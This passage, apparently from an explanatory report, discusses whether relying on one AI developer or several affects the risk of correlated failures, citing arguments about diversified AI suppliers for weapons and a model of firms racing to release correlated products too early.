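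The average harm is the same with one model or four, since an average of 1 percent of customers lose service each year. With four models, the chance that at least one fails is higher, at about 4 percent, but the other three still work. Having working alternatives matters little to a company that uses AI to write advertisements, but a great deal to payments, hospitals and defence, where the unaffected systems can take over urgent work.

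The advantage disappears if the models share faults. Developers that train on answers from each other's models, or start from the same open-weight model, may copy the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues argue that buying weapons from several contractors does not help much if all of them use one developer's AI to design their products, because a hacker could exploit one weakness across the whole army. They recommend that the AI behind such weapons also come from different projects.

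*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that firms are more likely to release products too early when their technologies are closely correlated. Separate companies that train nearly identical models could therefore still race to release them too early, and they would lack the protection that more varied models provide.

One advantage of concentration is that a single developer can repair a fault once for everybody. It could also train two models by different methods to avoid a total failure, but paying for two training runs would give up much of the saving that makes a single developer cheaper.
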